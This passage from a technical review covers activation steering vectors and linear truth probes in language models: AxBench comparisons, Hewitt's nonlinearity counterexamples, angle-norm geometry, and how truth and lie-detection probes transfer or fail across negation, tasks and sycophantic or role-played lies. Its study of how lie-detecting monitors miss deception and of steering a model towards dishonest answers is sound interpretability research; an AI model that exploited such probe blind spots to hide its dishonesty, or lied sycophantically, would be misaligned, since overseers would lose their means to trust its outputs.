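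The 42 percent figure probably overstates the rotation too. Each question's average comes from only five differences, so the averages would vary even if the questions had no effect. If the differences were entirely random, this calculation would still attribute about 20 percent of the variation to the question. The standard correction treats the part specific to each combination as random and subtracts a quarter of that part, or about 10 points, from the 42 percent, which leaves a little over 30 percent.

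Some of the remainder may be unrelated to the concept's own direction. When a model answers a gardening question in nautical language, its activations differ from those for a plain answer partly in ways specific to gardening. These differences, like the answer letters in the multiple-choice tests, vary between questions even if "nautical" always has the same direction. Still, concepts with a high share due to the question in one model tended to have a high share in others (rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87), so the pattern isn't specific to one model.

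### Prompting beats steering on AxBench

The most discouraging results for single vectors come from *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of 500 concepts by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). They took the concepts from labels for sparse autoencoder features and generated 144 training examples for each. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at two fixed layers per model. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then scored the best strength on five other instructions.

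A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The benchmark also measures how well each method detects a concept in text.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
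| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector per concept) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference in means but was much worse at steering, as in Shafran and Geva's tests.

Robertson and colleagues reply that tests with fixed layers and strengths can't distinguish a bad vector from a bad setting. For this benchmark, the objection applies only to the layers, because Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept. The layer clearly mattered, since the difference in means on Gemma-2-9B scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. But prompting scored about 1.07 on the same model, and a better layer is unlikely to close a gap that large.

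ReFT-r1 is better evidence that a good single vector exists. Like the difference in means, it adds one fixed vector per concept, at the same layers and with the same choice of strengths, but it scored more than twice as high. So for many of these concepts the problem was a poor vector, and searching over layers and strengths would not have fixed it.

Robertson and colleagues also compared steering with prompting on Gemma 3 27B. The best vector from the search beat the average of five prompts on 10 of the 20 concepts, and it trailed that average by more than 2 points only for evil and the Golden Gate Bridge. However, the best of the five prompts beat the best vector on 17 concepts. They chose both the best vector and the best prompt using the same questions that produced the scores, but they had far more vector settings than prompts to choose from.

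Careful tuning brought steering close to prompting, at least for these concepts. These concepts may be easier than the ones in the benchmark, which Wu and colleagues describe as skewed towards individual tokens. The scoring is also more lenient, because a fluent answer with no trace of the concept gets 50 out of 100 instead of zero.

### Predicting which concepts will steer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the logit lens to predict whether a vector will work before an operator spends hours on a search. The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the model and applies the model's final output step to it, skipping the remaining layers, to get an early guess at the next token. Billa defines a concept's linear accessibility at a layer as the share of prompts on which this guess is correct.

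In the main test, Billa built difference-in-means vectors for 24 concepts with two possible answers each and measured how far the vectors could raise the probability of a target word. Across five models, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. For "continent" on Llama-3.1-8B, accessibility peaked at 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77. Most concepts involving odd and even numbers had an accessibility below 0.05, and steering them had almost no effect.

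The explanation is that the later layers pass much of a steering vector on to the output unchanged. If the output step turns the vector into a higher score for the target word, steering works. Billa distinguishes three situations:

- The activation doesn't contain the concept yet, so no method can steer it there.
- The activation contains the concept, but in a form that the output step cannot read. A nonlinear method might work, while the difference in means fails.
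- The output step can read the concept, and the difference in means works.

In Gemma-2-2B, a trained linear probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. So a vector can fail at a layer where the concept is easy to detect, even when the concept's direction doesn't rotate between contexts. In another test, Billa tried to make the model answer "Paris" to prompts about London. Steering worked at layer 22 of 26 but changed nothing at the middle layer, which is a common default.

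The high correlations are partly due to concepts with almost no accessibility, which also show almost no steering effect. Without those concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but still at least 0.84 on three others. Across concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18, which could easily be chance. All the answers were single tokens, so the results may not apply to traits such as honesty.

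Gender is an exception that is hard to explain. Its accessibility was 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa suggests that the probability had little room to rise because it was already about 0.4. But by Shafran and Geva's formula, a word at 0.4 is nearly as responsive as a word can be, so the small effect probably has another cause.

The advice on layers doesn't apply to every concept either. Accessibility rose only in roughly the last quarter of the network, but most of the best layers Robertson and colleagues found for Gemma 3 27B were near the middle. Billa also found the middle layer suitable for refusal. Making the model say a particular word may require steering at a later layer than changing the manner of a whole response.

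### Vectors that transfer between languages and combine

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin make the broadest claim for fixed vectors. They argue that concept vectors transfer across languages and that adding several of them steers towards several concepts at once. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes their method. They train a nonlinear predictor of the concept at each layer, then compute its gradient g, the direction in which its score rises fastest, at each training example. They average the matrices ggᵀ over the examples and use the leading eigenvector of this average as the steering vector. While the model runs, they add one fixed vector at every layer.

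Averaging ggᵀ, where g is the gradient, is better than averaging g itself at finding an axis when the local directions disagree. If the gradient is (1, 0) on half of the examples and (−1, 0) on the other half, the average of g is zero. The average of ggᵀ still identifies the first coordinate, because the sign cancels in the product. But a fixed vector along that axis has only one sign, so it would push half of the inputs the wrong way.

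The team's larger study, published in *Science* in February 2026, covered 512 concepts: fears, moods, kinds of expert, favourite places and personas, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*. To find the vector for "conspiracy theorist", for example, the researchers used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) adds that the method also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi, and that newer and larger models were easier to steer. This breadth is good evidence that single vectors work for more than a few favoured concepts such as refusal.

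Beaglehole and colleagues added the vectors for dishonesty and Shakespearean English, and Llama-3.1-8B gave dishonest answers in that style. They note that earlier attempts to steer with such sums had failed. Their success doesn't show that either direction is the same in every context, because the effects of small pushes add at any one activation, J(v₁ + v₂) = Jv₁ + Jv₂, whether or not J changes elsewhere. It does show that the model's response stays roughly additive for pushes large enough to change the text.

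Transfer between languages is more relevant, because the same concept then appears in very different contexts. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, steering built from English syllogisms improved accuracy on logical reasoning in other languages by up to 36 percent, but it transferred only partly to other kinds of task. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that a vector transfers better between languages with similar representations, and that steering works best when the test data resembles the training data. Languages do seem to share a direction, but how well it works depends on how much the new input differs from the data used to find it.

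Beaglehole's team doesn't treat the problem as solved either. UC San Diego lists adapting the steering to specific inputs among the next steps.

### From an average score to a single input

Most of these results are averages over many inputs, and how much we can infer from them about single inputs depends on the scale. The utility score that Robertson and colleagues use has a maximum of 100, and a perfectly coherent answer without the concept scores 50. If the average is 90, at most 20% of answers can score 50 or less, because 20% at 50 and 80% at 100 already average 90. If the average is 75, up to half of the answers could lack the concept completely.

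The log-odds in the multiple-choice tests have no upper limit, so a few very large successes there can outweigh many reversals like those Braun and colleagues counted.

Utility also can't show whether an input is anti-steerable, because it doesn't compare the steered answer with the unsteered one. A professional tone had the highest score of all 20 concepts on each of the three models. But these models usually sound professional anyway, so the vector probably accounts for only part of that score. If the vector made some answers slightly less professional, they would still score well. Finding such reversals would require rating every answer with and without steering and counting how often the concept became weaker.

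A high average is still good evidence that one vector works for most inputs of the kind tested, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. If a vector works on all 100 test questions, its failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and the test puts no limit on its failure rate for other kinds of questions.

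## One vector that steers for four tasks at four strengths

In November 2026, John Hewitt of Columbia University published a single steering vector that makes a model do four different things at four strengths. It is a counterexample to the assumption behind most tuning of steering strength, that a stronger push gives more of the same behaviour until the text breaks down.

### Addition and scaling

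The volume-control assumption has a precise form. In a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah acknowledged that an earlier definition of the linear representation hypothesis had conflated two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other, which Olah considers much deeper, is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which requires two properties:

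- Composition as addition: the model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. Feedback in an informal style, for example, is the sum of a vector for feedback and one for informality.
- Intensity as scaling: the length of a feature's vector represents how strongly the feature is present, or how confident the model is that it is. If a text is probably about Monday but leaves some doubt, the Monday vector is shorter.

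An activation is then a sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where each w is a feature's direction and each x its intensity.

A circle of weekdays can satisfy both properties. Each day has its own ray from the centre, and moving outwards along Monday's ray means "more Monday". Olah therefore expected the discovery of multidimensional features to change most interpretability research only slightly. If the two properties failed, researchers would have to revisit basic questions, such as how to think about a model's weights. Olah was not confident that these definitions would last.

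### Hewitt's two experiments

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained steering vectors by gradient descent instead of computing a difference in means. The training makes the desired responses more likely and includes a KL penalty, which usually discourages unnecessary changes to the model's output. Hewitt used common language models and steering goals. In one task, the prompt asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, and steering succeeds if a language model judges that the response has negative sentiment.

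One experiment produced a vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding αᵢv steers the model for task i alone. This contradicts intensity as scaling, which predicts that adding a larger multiple of v steers the model more strongly for the same task. The experiment doesn't test composition as addition, because it uses only one vector.

The other experiment produced two vectors that each steer for a different task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. This contradicts the idea that vectors compose by addition, which predicts that the model would do both original tasks. Adding vectors does sometimes combine their effects, as when Beaglehole and colleagues got dishonest answers in Shakespearean English, but Hewitt's result means an operator can't assume it will.

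### Competition between tasks may be enough

Hewitt interprets the results as evidence of highly nonlinear processing. However, a model whose logits respond to v in a perfectly linear way could produce the same behaviour. Suppose the model chooses between an ordinary response (k = 0) and four tasks (k = 1 to 4), and the logit of option k at strength α is

10kα − 5k²

Each logit is a straight line in α. The higher-numbered tasks start lower but rise faster:

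| Strength | Ordinary response | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | −20 | −45 | −80 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −15 | −40 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | 0 | 35 | 60 | 75 | 80 |

The vector is a mixture of directions for all four tasks. It pushes hardest towards task 4 at every strength, but task 4 starts so far behind that the push isn't noticeable at strength 1. After the softmax, the leading option in each row has a probability of about 99 percent.

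The same mechanism can explain why adding two vectors produces an unrelated task. Suppose tasks 1 and 2 start at −5, the unrelated task starts at −15, and the ordinary response stays at 0. One vector raises task 1 by 10, the other raises task 2 by 10, and each raises the unrelated task by 12. Either vector alone brings its own task to 5 and the unrelated task only to −3. Together, they bring the unrelated task to 9, above tasks 1 and 2, which are both at 5.

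This is only a sketch, because real responses are many tokens long and a response can have a negative tone while also doing something else. But it means Hewitt's results could arise even if the model represents each task linearly. To check, one could measure the log-odds of each task's responses against ordinary ones at many strengths. If the log-odds of task 1 keep rising even as task 2's responses become dominant, competition is enough to explain the results. If they fall, the model's response to v changes with distance.

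### Are trained vectors a fair test?

Hewitt anticipates the objection that these vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of coordinates to meet a few requirements, and may well find a combination that never occurs when the model reads ordinary text. The experiments would then show how the network behaves when pushed in an unusual direction, but not how it represents concepts.

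Hewitt disagrees and sees no reason to call a difference in means or a sparse autoencoder's vector more natural than a trained vector. An average over activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt accepts that some definition of naturalness might exclude the counterexamples, but asks anyone who relies on such a definition to state and defend it.

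Good steering doesn't really answer the objection, because a vector can steer well without being the one the model uses. Shukla tested this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* for 950 concepts on Gemma-2-2B-IT. The study decomposed steering vectors from four methods into sparse autoencoder features and checked whether the top 20 included the feature for the intended concept. The top 20 included it in at most 0.4 percent of cases, which was not significantly better than chance for any method at any of the five layers tested.

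Shukla's result partly supports Hewitt's critics by suggesting that effective steering reveals little about representation. But it also undermines the contrast their argument depends on, between strange trained vectors and ordinary ones that correspond to the model's features. Sparse autoencoders identify those features imperfectly, which may partly explain the low recovery rate.

Some evidence suggests that networks can violate intensity as scaling even when no one searches for a vector that does so. Hewitt cites recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence by representing positions in onion-like layers, where a vector's length carries information that, under the linear view, direction should carry. These networks are quite unlike today's language models, though.

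A more persuasive test would take vectors trained for a single task, or computed as a difference in means, and apply them at many strengths. If the model often switched to an unrelated task as the strength changed, intensity as scaling would fail in ordinary use. If it almost never did, Hewitt's vectors would matter little to most operators, though they would still show that the property doesn't always hold.

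Hewitt grants that a network may use a direction linearly in some contexts and calls this an interesting approximation, but argues that safety work shouldn't rely on it. In Hewitt's view, researchers should expect a network to process any intervention in a complex way, test interventions rigorously, and choose whichever methods work best for controlling and monitoring models.

This advice holds even if the vectors are unnatural. A good result at strength 2 is weak evidence about strength 3, so a careful evaluation would cover every strength and combination of vectors that the operator plans to use. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* had already recommended checking for side effects with small versions of popular benchmarks and with perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text) on high-quality writing. These tests can detect general damage but might miss a fluent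 response to the wrong task, so evaluators also need to examine what the steered model writes.

### One strength turns activations by different angles

Steering strength is hard to interpret even for an ordinary vector, because adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of the activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the two effects and defines an activation's concept score as its cosine similarity with the concept direction.

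In two dimensions, let the concept direction be (1, 0) and the steering strength 5, so that steering adds (5, 0) to every activation:

| Activation | After steering | Angle turned | Concept score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | (5, 5) | 45° | 0 → 0.71 | 5 → 7.1 |
| (0, 20) | (5, 20) | 14° | 0 → 0.24 | 20 → 20.6 |
| (3, 4) | (8, 4) | 27° | 0.60 → 0.89 | 5 → 8.9 |
| (−3, 4) | (2, 4) | 63° | −0.60 → 0.45 | 5 → 4.5 |

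Steering at strength α turns an activation of length r by arctan(α/r) if the activation is at right angles to the concept, so the same strength turns a short activation further than a long one. The effect also depends on the activation's starting direction. Steering nearly doubles the length of (3, 4) but shortens (−3, 4), although both start with length 5.

This matters more for some models than others. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activations in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen have fairly similar lengths, so the table exaggerates the problem for most of their tokens. Lengths vary much more in Gemma.

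### Turning and lengthening, tested separately

Aparin and Gaintseva studied seven models from these three families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered at three quarters of each model's depth, using difference-in-means vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment. They also trained linear probes on the original activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the activations' length alone. Probes trained on the rescaled activations did almost as well as those trained on the originals, while probes trained on length alone did little better than guessing.

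This is consistent with intensity as scaling, which concerns the length of one feature's vector within the sum. These probes used the length of the whole activation. If the Monday vector gets longer and everything else stays the same, the activation turns towards Monday, and a probe on the rescaled activation can still detect the change. Also, a linear probe on length can only learn that longer or shorter activations tend to have the concept, so it would miss a concept that appears only at intermediate lengths.

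The steering experiments compared methods that bring every token to the same concept score, γ. One method adds as much of the vector as needed and lets the activation's length change. Another turns the activation by the same angle but keeps its original length. When γ was high, the method that kept the length worsened perplexity and scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, much more than the other did.

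They then kept γ at 0.7 and changed only the length of the steered activations. Making them 20 percent longer than the originals improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steering tasks stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all lengths tested. Since 20 percent was the largest increase they tried, the best value may be higher.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the concept, and the geometry makes this plausible. If an activation starts at right angles to the concept, turning it to a score of 0.7 without changing its length shrinks its original content to √(1 − 0.7²), or 71 percent. Making the activation 20 percent longer raises that to 86 percent. Adding the steering vector until the score reaches 0.7 keeps all of the original content but makes the activation 40 percent longer.

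Preserving the length doesn't always cause the damage, however. With one fixed strength for all tokens, restoring the original length after adding the vector made little difference. Turning every activation by a fixed angle also preserved the length, but it raised perplexity much more at high strengths. The distribution of concept scores across tokens therefore also matters.

### Four strengths are also four angles

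Aparin and Gaintseva's geometry helps explain Hewitt's first result. If an activation has length 10 and is at right angles to v, steering along v at strengths of 5, 10, 20 and 40 turns it by 27, 45, 63 and 76 degrees. Hewitt's steered activations therefore point in four different directions, even though the same vector was added each time. Many transformers rescale activations before each layer, so the next layer's inputs differ mainly in direction.

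Repeating Hewitt's experiment while controlling angle and length separately would show which one determines the task the vector steers for. If the angle does, one fixed strength could steer for different tasks on short and long activations.

The steering strength can also depend on the activation. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) analysed how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made a small Qwen model better at mathematics by editing its weights. It showed that the edit amounts to pushing activations along a fixed direction related to repetitive looping, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. Training the rule that sets the strength, while keeping the direction fixed, improved the results further. Such a rule can correct for differences in length and starting angle, but if the concept's direction rotates between contexts,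 the rule can only change how far activations are pushed along the same line.

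## The search for one truth direction

Researchers have tested single directions for truth on a wider range of data than for any other concept. Most of this work uses probes, so a direction counts as successful if it separates true statements from false ones, even if adding it to the model's activations doesn't change what the model writes.

The studies measure different things. Some give the model a finished statement and test whether a probe can classify it as true or false. Others test whether a probe can detect that an answer the model has just written is correct, or that the model is lying. A probe for one of these tasks may fail on another even if the model represents factual truth the same way in all of them.

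### True and false statements separate

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets of simple statements, such as claims that a city is in a country. Each dataset has one topic and one sentence template, so its statements differ little except in the names and whether they are true. Marks and Tegmark used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

To find where the models represent whether a statement is true, they took a prompt that placed Chicago in Canada and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the statement shifted the model's output towards "true", so they studied the activations there.

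True and false statements separated clearly along the main directions of variation. In the two larger models, probes fitted only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with more than 95 percent accuracy. The comparisons and translations have almost no words in common, so shared wording is unlikely to explain this result.

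A probe might still be detecting likely text instead of true text. Negated statements help to separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. Truth and probability correlated at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated, which suggests that the models represent more than plausibility.

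The direction separating true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13B model, the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite, while in the 70B model they were the same. For plain and negated statements about cities, the 13B model's directions were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and the same in later layers.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations contain several features that correlate with truth. One might be truth itself, and another might be how closely the city and country in a statement are associated. A close association goes with truth in plain statements but with falsehood in negated ones. A probe fitted only on plain statements can use both features, and the second then causes errors on statements containing "not".

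### Why probes fail on negated statements

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had reported such failures a few months earlier. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses small neural networks as probes, on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. At the last layer, accuracy was 83 percent on scientific facts and 41 percent on negated ones. Across three layers and two topics, accuracy on negated statements was below 50 percent in five of six cases.

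Levinstein and Herrmann then added the plain versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60 percent. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data rather than truth itself.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation and a repair. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane, and modelled an activation as

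a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P + noise

Here μ is the average activation for the topic and sentence type, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction that points toward true statements when they are affirmative and toward false statements when they are negated. The activation for a true statement minus that for a false one is therefore 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones.

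A difference-in-means probe fitted on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine between the affirmative and the negated difference is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

For the table, we assume that both differences have length 4 and that activations scatter around their means with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Length of t_G | Length of t_P | Cosine between the two differences | AUROC on negated statements, affirmative probe | AUROC on either kind, probe along t_G |
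|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.73 | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

In every row, the single direction t_G works for both affirmative and negated statements, even in the first row, where the affirmative probe ranks most pairs of negated statements backwards. So a shared direction can exist even when a probe fails to transfer. In this model, affirmative data alone can't identify t_G, because t_G + t_P separates affirmative statements better.

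The best direction for telling true statements from false ones differs between affirmative and negated statements, but one compromise direction can still work for both. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that truth is universal across both kinds of statement but is not a single direction, which is right only about the best direction for each kind.

The repair worked well in tests beyond its training data. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, the resulting classifier was 94 percent accurate on simple statements. On more realistic scenarios in which Llama 3 8B itself produced lies, it reached 95 percent, compared with 79 percent for ordinary logistic regression. Bürger acknowledged that t_G may not be a basic feature of the model, since a mixture of other features can't be ruled out. If t_G is a mixture, its parts could stop varying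 together on new data, as t_G and t_P do when statements are negated.

A more recent test is encouraging. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction once in Qwen3-32B, using four sets of 354 statements about cities and translations and their negations. The same direction, without refitting, had an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on 200 held-out statements in each of 15 fine-tuned versions of the model. But at a threshold strict enough to limit the false-positive rate to 1 percent, the median true-positive rate was only 50 percent.

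### The reversal happens in early layers

Most of these studies looked at one or a few layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes for plain statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of those statements, their AUROC was about 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they scored the false statement higher in nearly every pair of one true and one false statement. They recovered only in the middle layers.

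Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of Bürger's two directions explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent and t_G about 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent, and by the middle layers t_G was dominant. If we treat these shares as squared lengths in the formula above, the cosine is −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore interpret the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing, not a lasting property of how it represents truth. This matches the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw in an older model. A near-perfect score on one kind of statement is thus a poor guide to the best layer for a probe, because the score was just as good where the probe labelled negated statements the wrong way round.

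The early layers can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, though, because all three layers they tested were among the last nine of 60. They also used an older model and nonlinear probes, and they read the activation at the last word instead of the full stop. Any of these differences could have affected their results.

The prompt and the difficulty of the task affect transfer too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the fitted direction was almost at right angles to the one fitted without the question. At some layers, probes fitted without the question did much worse on activations recorded with it. (A whole conversation can change the context far more, and can even reverse a factuality direction.)

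Asking the model to judge correctness also helped probes for arithmetic with two operations transfer to simple facts. Transfer was weak without the question, but with it the probes' average AUROC on simple facts was 0.96. The question may bring the model's representations of different tasks closer together.

Harder tasks were a bigger obstacle. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe fitted on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe fitted on the two-city version scored only 0.57 on them. In multi-step arithmetic, true and false equations were hard to separate linearly even with a probe fitted on the same task, so choosing a better shared direction can't solve the problem.

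### Training on one benchmark or on forty

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, studied more than short factual statements. They fitted a logistic regression probe on Llama 2 7B Chat using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The probe was 82 percent accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54 percent on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50 percent.

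Fine-tuning results suggest that the probe's linearity was not the main problem. Liu and colleagues trained the whole model to judge TruthfulQA answers, and it reached 80 percent accuracy on TruthfulQA but only 57 percent elsewhere. This far more flexible classifier failed in much the same way as the probe, probably because a model can't learn from a single benchmark which of its regularities have to do with truth.

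They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 types of task, and tested them on three other types. Accuracy rose to about 70 percent. Adding more types of task generally helped, but using 800 examples per dataset was hardly better than using 10. This makes sense if each dataset has its own misleading correlations, because more examples from the same dataset repeat those correlations, while new datasets tend to cancel them out.

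Liu and colleagues take the result as support for a universal "truthfulness hyperplane", the boundary between true and false that a linear probe draws. But 70 percent accuracy still means many errors, although Mistral 7B did better, at 77 percent. Their probes also combined the outputs of attention heads from several layers, so the results support a shared boundary in that combined space. This is a weaker claim than saying that a single direction in the residual stream at one layer separates true from false.

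### What a cosine of 0.5 shows

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached the most pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They tested whether probes could predict if a model's own answers were correct, mainly using the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Their seven datasets covered factual questions, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics.

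Probes for three sets of factual questions transferred well to one another. In most other combinations, the transferred probe did much worse than one fitted on the target task. The cosine similarity between probes was mostly below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as near-orthogonal. This similarity correlated with transfer performance (r = 0.59), but accounted for only about 35 percent of the variation in transfer.

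A cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, is about 30 standard deviations above chance in this model's 3,584 dimensions. In the last row of the table on negation, two difference vectors with a cosine of 0.5 gave a transfer AUROC of 0.92.

Such a value also does not rule out a good compromise direction. If every pair of seven unit vectors had a cosine of 0.5, their average would have a cosine of 0.76 with each of them. That would fall to 0.48 with pairwise cosines of 0.1, and to 0.38 with pairwise cosines of zero. A threshold of 0.5 puts all three cases in the same category, although the first has a large shared component and the last has none.

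Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, using a penalty that limits each probe to few coordinates, and found that probes for different tasks used mostly different coordinates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when several coordinates contain the same information, the penalty may keep any one of them. Two probes can therefore use different coordinates to detect the same thing.

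Their better evidence comes from testing probes on new tasks rather than from angles. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on that task. The researchers then used labelled data from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the six tasks' probes, but this still did worse than the probe fitted on the seventh. A more complex classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a rule for choosing between them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

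But a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven specialised ones. Adding the specialised probes together worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues treat this as a sign of orthogonality, because overlapping directions would interfere destructively when added. Only directions that partly oppose each other interfere this way. Seven copies of the same direction would add up without loss, so the sum's success doesn't show whether the directions are orthogonal or identical.

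Adjusting the alarm threshold did not solve the transfer problem. On unseen tasks, ordinary probes accepted 34 percent of wrong answers and 52 percent of correct ones on average. The most cautious method for setting the threshold lowered these rates to 9 and 24 percent. When a probe ranks answers poorly, a stricter threshold mostly trades wrongly accepted answers for wrongly rejected ones.

### Better transfer from simple statements

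In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded more optimistically that consistent truth directions do emerge, but only in more capable models. They repeated the negation test on eight Llama models, fitting probes on affirmative statements about one topic and testing them on negated versions of those statements. The probes transferred on none of the six topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

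However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even 0.55. The choice of layer may also explain part of the trend. They used layer 12 for the 8B base model, and Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong at that layer in the instruction-tuned version. The AUROC for that case is 0.5 in the table on negation, so we might expect probes to succeed on some topics and fail on others. A probe at a later layer might have succeeded on all six.

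Next, Bao and colleagues fitted probes on affirmative and negated statements about all the topics together. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to questions from MMLU and TriviaQA. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes fitted on MMLU itself, possibly because the model hasn't learned many of the answers. The MMLU labels would then often differ from what the model represents as true, while simple facts would give a cleaner training signal.

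They also used a probe to filter the model's answers to TriviaQA questions. The probe accepted 80 percent of the answers, and 64 percent of those were correct, compared with 55 percent of all answers. The probe clearly transfers to this task, but it misses most errors. From these figures, we calculate that it kept about 93 percent of the correct answers and rejected only about 35 percent of the wrong ones.

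These results don't directly contradict the ones on orthogonality. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the model can't explain the difference. But Bao and colleagues used simple statements that balance affirmative and negated forms, and read an earlier layer. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers to one type of question, which can differ in many ways besides correctness. A direction fitted on simple statements may generalize to question answering even if one fitted on biology questions doesn't generalize to mathematics.

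### The truthfulness spectrum

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are partly right because a model has some truth directions that work across many domains, some that work in only one, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Their data covers five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added two kinds of lying:

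- Sycophantic lies: the model first answers a science or mathematics question on its own. It then gets the question again from a user who claims expertise and states a preferred answer. If the model switches to that answer, the switch counts as a lie.
- Expectation-inverted lies: the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so true statements count as lies and false ones as honest.

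Within each domain, probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did well on each.

The reversed labels explain part of the failure. If the prompt did not affect how the model represents literal truth, an ordinary truth probe would rank the inverted examples almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Its AUROC is about 0.55, which suggests that the request to pretend also changes the activations.

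To match the labels on both ordinary and inverted examples, the joint probe must give true statements high scores in one context and low scores in the other, so it can't be detecting literal truth alone. It may instead detect something closer to whether the model is doing what the user expects, which is useful to know but is a different concept.

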